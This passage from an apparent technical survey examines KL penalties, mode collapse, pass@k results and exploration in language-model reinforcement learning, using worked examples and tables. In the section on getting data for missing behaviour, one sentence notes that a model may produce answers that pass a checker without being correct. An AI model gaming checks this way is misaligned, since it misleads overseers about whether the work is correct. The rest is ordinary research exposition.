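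### Is the KL penalty to blame for lost diversity?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even perfect training often produces a narrow range of responses, because that is what maximizes the objective. In one common case, rewards differ and β is very small, so the highest-reward response gets nearly all the probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference. In the other common case, rewards are equal, so responses that were rare under the reference stay rare.

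The first situation reduces variety among good responses, but in the second, the trained model is exactly as varied among equally good answers as the reference was. GX-Chen and colleagues count both as collapse because they require every high-reward response to have a high probability.

Their main language-model experiment shows that training can strengthen a baseline's preference as well as preserve it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else. According to the odds rule, the two answers should have kept their original ratio. Instead, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured.

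One possible explanation is the training process itself. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training with checkable answers and no KL term. If one correct solution starts out more likely than the others, it eventually takes all the probability, even though the reward does not favor it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty only works against that pressure. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

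A model that can't represent the ideal policy may also become narrow. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when β is small, a slight advantage in correctness outweighs any difference in divergence from the reference. Suppose training can reach only two policies. One is varied, correct 98% of the time, and has a divergence of 1. The other repeats a few safe answers, is always correct, and has a divergence of 5. The narrow policy scores higher once β is below 0.02/4, or 0.005.

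*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the best KL-regularized policy. But a positive probability can still be too small to matter. At β = 0.05, if two responses are equally likely under the reference and one has a reward one point lower, the best policy gives it only about two billionths of the other's probability.

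Raising β gives limited protection. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence in both directions during training. A stronger penalty quickly reduced D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), which it targets, but D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly. The second measure is high when the new model has stopped doing things the reference did. A model can therefore stay within the reference's range of behaviour while losing much of that range. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that penalizing the second measure would also fail, because large rewards can overwhelm the penalty.

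GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Among the responses whose reward is above a threshold, their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), picks the one most likely under the reference as the anchor. It then sets the reward of each of the others to the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the anchor is under the reference. These additions exactly cancel the differences in reference probability, so the best policy makes all these responses equally likely. At β = 0.1, a response that is a tenth as likely as the anchor under the reference gets 0.23 extra.

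In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA gave both answers about equally often without becoming less accurate. In a test on creative questions, the version of MARA with an ordinary KL penalty scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 for the algorithm it modifies. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14, which is within the noise, and a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

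MARA also stops the reference from keeping rare responses rare. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.7 and β = 0.05, it would play B and C 44% of the time each, although nine draws support B and only one supports C. MARA is therefore safest where a program can check which responses are good.

### When the reward model is worse than the reference

A reward model can also be biased, and people's judgements may favour long or heavily formatted answers regardless of their content. The reward therefore may not favour better behaviour than the baseline's, although the argument against inheriting the baseline's habits assumes that it does.

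*BA-DPO* (2026) proposes a correction for such biases and treats the reference as the standard to return to. It measures response length and how often a model adds signatures or formatting, on a scale where ordinary DPO is 0% and the reference is 100%. It also checks whether the trained model predicts people's choices better when two responses differ in one of these features, which would suggest that the model has learned the feature as a shortcut. For biases of this kind, deferring to the reference is the smaller error.

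The odds rule applies here too. Suppose the reference signs 2% of its answers and the reward model overrates signed answers by 0.3 points. At β = 0.5, the trained model signs 3.6% of its answers. At β = 0.1, it signs 29%. Lowering β weakens the penalty that preserves the reference's bad habits, but it also increases the effect of the reward model's errors, and adjusting β can't separate the two effects.

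A designer can tell whether a bad habit came from the reference or from training by comparing how often it occurs before and after training. If it was already common in the reference and training hardly changed it, the reference is the likely source. If it became much more common, the reward or the training process is more likely. The designer can correct a habit of the reference before the penalized training starts, without lowering β. For example, if further fine-tuning reduced the odds of a bad habit from 100:1 to even, any reward advantage for the alternative would then make it more likely than the habit. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that developers almost always use the initial fine-tuned model as the reference, and argues that the field has overlooked the question of which model to use.

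## Can training reach behaviour that the baseline almost never shows?

The best action in the four-action example is D, which wins 95% of the time but is never played by the baseline. SPIBB, confidence bounds, the KL penalty and the χ² penalty all keep D's probability at zero, so none of them can do better than B's 80% win rate.

### What keeps D at zero

They do so for different reasons, which a small change to the example separates. Suppose someone tries D 100 times in a separate trial, wins 95 times, and adds the results to the dataset:

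| Method | D's probability before the trial | D's probability after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB with N∧ = 5 | 0 | 99% |
| Lower confidence bound | 0 | 100% |
| KL penalty, any β above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| χ² penalty, any β above 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only a lack of data kept the pessimistic learner from playing D. SPIBB also has a hard rule, which keeps D's probability at the baseline's value of zero until D's count in the data reaches the threshold. Under the two penalties, more evidence makes no difference, because the penalty for playing D is infinite. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that the KL penalty is infinite here by the standard convention.

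Setting β to exactly zero removes the infinite penalty, but the data is still missing. With the original 100 draws, the learner would then act greedily and play C.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero. The penalty for an unusual response is therefore large but finite, though this can make little difference in practice. If the reference played D once in a million times, a KL-penalized learner with exact estimates would prefer D to B only if β were below 0.013, and the chance of finding D in a dataset of 100 draws would be one in 10,000.

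### Why a fixed dataset leaves no safe way to choose D

Two possible worlds differ only in how often action D wins, which is 95% of the time in the first and 5% in the second. The baseline never plays D, so it produces the same kinds of records in both worlds, and a learner can't use them to tell the worlds apart. B wins 80% of the time in both, so moving probability x from B to D raises the win rate by 0.15x in the first world and lowers it by 0.75x in the second. A learner that must avoid a loss in both worlds has to set x to zero.

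An assumption from outside the data can decide between possibilities that fit the data equally well. A doctor might expect a 20 mg dose to work about as well as 15 mg and 25 mg, which the records do cover. But records without any 20 mg doses can't confirm that.

### How new data can repeat the old gaps

Many learners get more than one dataset. Laroche and colleagues designed SPIBB for a single fixed batch, and they distinguish that setting from the multi-batch one, where a learner trains successive policies on fresh batches. Gaps in the data may remain even after several rounds if each new batch comes from a policy that avoids whatever the last batch didn't cover.

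With N∧ = 5, SPIBB's first policy plays B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. If that policy becomes the next baseline, C's count reaches five after about 400 more plays, and the learner can then drop C. D's count stays at zero however many rounds follow.

The pessimistic learner does worse because it also gets stuck on an action it has already tried. It starts by always playing A, whose lower bound is 0.44, against 0.28 for B. If it collects its own data from then on, A's bound rises towards 0.60, but B's bound stays at 0.28 because B still has only nine draws, so the learner never returns to B. If the old baseline had kept collecting the data, the learner would have switched to B after about 285 draws.

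*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that such failures are general. It models customers who use earlier reviews to choose between products. Each customer picks what looks best, and nobody experiments for the benefit of later customers. Customers may be optimistic or pessimistic, as long as their beliefs stay within confidence intervals of a given width. The paper derives "stark learning failures" for any such behaviour, including plain greedy choice. A good product with a few unlucky early reviews can lose its customers and therefore miss out on the reviews that would have corrected its reputation.

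### Does reinforcement learning only make known answers more frequent?

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model generates its own training data, so it can in principle find something new. Researchers disagree about whether it does, or whether training only makes it more likely to give answers that the starting model (the *base model*) could already give.

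The standard measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that it succeeds within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training makes seven of the problems certain and the other three impossible, pass@1 and pass@128 both become 70%.

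*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the base models they started from, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

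A model can reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers also read the reasoning. Among the hardest school-level problems that each model solved, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's strength.

They also tested a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. It left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, even though one might expect the penalty to preserve the base model's range.

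Evidence that training can reach behaviour the baseline almost never shows came from ProRL, a recipe that Nvidia researchers published in 2025. It trains for thousands of steps, keeps a KL penalty, and periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. The researchers reported new solutions on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles built from letter grids.

Wu and colleagues then checked ProRL's models question by question, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both solved 2,388. On one hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt,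 compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with the base model's 40%.

ProRL reached some new answers, but it lost more than it gained. Some of these gains and losses may just be rare successes that appeared in one set of samples and not in the other, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

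### A task that the base model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a cleaner case by adapting an old computer game into a programming language that no model could have seen before. In the game, players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape. On one family of these puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

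Ordinary training did not improve the model. When every attempt in a group scores zero, none beats the group's average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) notes that "zero rewards yield zero gradients", so the model doesn't change.

Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding programs for each test they passed. Training with partial credit alone stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to a reward for passing every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

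This is strong evidence that training can do more than raise the frequency of answers already within practical reach. The result depended on a reward that distinguished near misses from hopeless attempts. In other tests, the trained models did well on harder or recombined versions of familiar problems, but kept failing on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its controlled experiments, training improved pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had not covered heavily, and only when the problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining does cover the usual mathematics benchmarks heavily, and problems that the model fails on every attempt are beyond that edge.

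### What the 2026 results add

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls. Training usually makes eight attempts at each problem. A problem solved even once in eight attempts is almost certain to be solved within 256, so further practice on it can't raise pass@256. That practice still narrows the model's range of solutions, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. The researchers found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of losses on other problems hid this gain.

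They then trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. These updates contained no correct answers at all. Their version of the reward gives −1 for a failure without subtracting the group's average, so training pushed down the wrong answers and left more probability for everything else. A related method, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, produced these pass@256 scores:

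| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO or REINFORCE | Weighted towards unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 (REINFORCE) | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 (REINFORCE) | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 46.7 (GRPO) | 63.3 |

REINFORCE is the basic algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on. On two of the three benchmarks, the method mainly prevents drops in score. The clear gain is on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain means solving three more.

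Theory suggests why pass/fail rewards work poorly for very rare answers. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model in which each prompt has one correct response. If the base model gives that response with probability α, the number of checked attempts needed grows roughly as 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the response's length. A checker that marks each step avoids this exponential growth. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, blind guessing takes around 10²⁰ attempts if the checker marks only the finished answer, but at most about 200 guesses if it marks every step.

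Not all recent evidence points towards new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the output distribution, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Results on transfer are also mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model trained on number puzzles learned when to use solution patterns that the researchers had kept out of its training. But in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills helped little with tasks that also required an unfamiliar skill.

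Reinforcement learning now appears able to take a model beyond what its base can do. However, the finding that the standard recipe, which uses pass/fail rewards on familiar kinds of problems, mostly makes existing answers more reliable and loses some rare ones has held up well. Nearly all the evidence on both points comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Much larger systems have since proved mathematical results that no one had been able to prove, so their output clearly isn't limited to solutions someone had already written down. But those systems combine stronger base models with search and large numbers of attempts, so their successes don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

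### Replacing the reference

ProRL's resets are one way to loosen the hold of the original model. Suppose the learner finds the best KL-penalized policy, makes it the new reference, and repeats. Each round multiplies every action's probability by exp(r̂(a)/β) and rescales, so after m rounds

π_m(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp( m · r̂(a)/β )

This is the policy that a single round would give with β/m in place of β. If the reward estimates stay the same, resetting the reference is therefore another way of weakening the penalty. The four-action example shows the consequences at β = 0.5:

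| Rounds | Equivalent single β | Win rate with exact estimates | Win rate with estimates from 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.616 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.685 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.769 | 0.266 |

Resets let a cautious learner keep improving when its estimates are good, but when data is thin they lead it gradually to the same bad policy that a small β would have produced at once. The probability of D stays at zero however many rounds are run. If the reference played D once in a million times and the learner knew how good D was, D would overtake B in round 39.

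The penalty limits how far the policy can move in each round, but the limit compounds when the reference is updated between rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, no action can become more than 7.4 times as likely in one round, but over ten rounds the limit is 485 million times. When successive shifts go in the same direction, the KL divergence from the starting policy can also be much larger than the sum of the divergences in each round. For example, shifting a bell curve with a variance of 1 by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005. After ten such shifts, these divergences sum to 0.05, but the divergence from the starting curve is 0.5, and after 100 shifts it is 50. A developer who measures only the divergence from the latest reference would see 0.005 every time.

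In real training, though, resetting the reference seems to do more than weaken the penalty. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced TR-DPO, a version of DPO that updates the reference during training. The paper reports better quality and less overoptimization than with ordinary DPO, even though the model ends further from its starting point. Lowering the penalty weight β alone did not achieve comparable results.

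*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason the two can differ. The formula above assumes that each round reaches the best policy, but real training takes small steps. In the simplest case, the push on each action is proportional to how often the policy already takes it. If the baseline played D once in a million times, the first push on B would be about 50,000 times as strong as the push on D, although D is better. B would take over, and D would end up rarer than before.

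The researchers call this *coverage collapse*. They construct a problem where the base model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best response. Training then drives that response's probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially long. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit the final improvement is too weak to stop the collapse. This is consistent with the low pass@128 that Yue and colleagues found with a small KL coefficient, though the cause may have been different.

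Frequent resets allow a strong penalty in each round, which keeps rare good responses from becoming even rarer, and the policy can still change a lot over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that how much data and training several algorithms of this kind need depends on how often the base model produces the best response. An answer that the base model hardly ever gives therefore still takes a lot of data and training to learn.

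Resets also have limits in practice. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps and then reversed. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 restarted progress. An answer with a probability of 1 in 500 has a 3% chance of appearing in 16 attempts and a 64% chance in 512.

A reset removes the tie to the policy that people originally trusted. A developer can keep part of that protection by storing the original model and also limiting the total divergence from it.

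### Getting data on the missing behaviour

Many recent recipes drop the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the reference and helps limit overoptimization. Dropping it adds no new evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even when a program checks the answers, a model may produce answers that pass the check without being correct.

Collecting fresh judgements of the policy's own responses addresses the lack of evidence directly. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses preference training in terms of coverage. Old data may cover a new policy badly, but data that the new policy has just generated cover it with a density ratio of 1. If the learner overrates C and starts playing it often, judgements of the next batch will reveal the mistake, though someone has to put up with the bad responses until it is corrected. The new batch also contains only what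 the policy already does, so it won't include D.

To find D, the learner has to try it on purpose. If it played D in 1% of its turns, it would collect about 20 draws in 2,000 plays, enough for a pessimistic learner to prefer D to A. If D had lost every time, the learner would have given up about 12 wins. That loss is small in a game, but the risk could be unacceptable if D were an untested drug dose. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024) seeks a compromise for industrial systems that collect data in repeated rounds. It trains a varied set of policies to explore different gaps, while limiting how much reward they can sacrifice. In its tests, the policies explored more without performing worse than the behaviour policy.

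An algorithm can easily try four actions in turn, but a prompt has far too many possible responses for that. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves, for a simplified language model, that efficient exploration requires a base model that already covers good responses. Tuyls and colleagues, who reward novelty, consider deliberate exploration essential for training to go beyond sharpening the base model, but they leave open how far it can go.

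Demonstrations let a model learn behaviour without first having to find it by sampling. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find the limits of what a model could solve. They then trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to twenty problems, ten that it first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond the 256-attempt limit, and continued with ordinary GRPO. After three such rounds, average pass@256 over five models was 9.8 points above the base models, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by half a point.

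Wu and colleagues' comparison on a single base model and dataset supports the same conclusion. Supervised training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. Supervised training did less well than reinforcement learning on several benchmarks when the model had only one attempt, so a developer may want to use both.

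Demonstrations can also correct the reference before the penalized training begins. If they raised D's probability in the reference from zero to 1% and lowered A's by the same amount, the KL-penalized learner with exact estimates and β = 0.1 would play D 18% of the time, and its win rate would rise from 0.685 to 0.73. But this requires a teacher who already knows that D is good. The reference then depends on the teacher's judgement as well as on the baseline, and if the teacher is wrong about D, the penalty will help preserve that mistake too.
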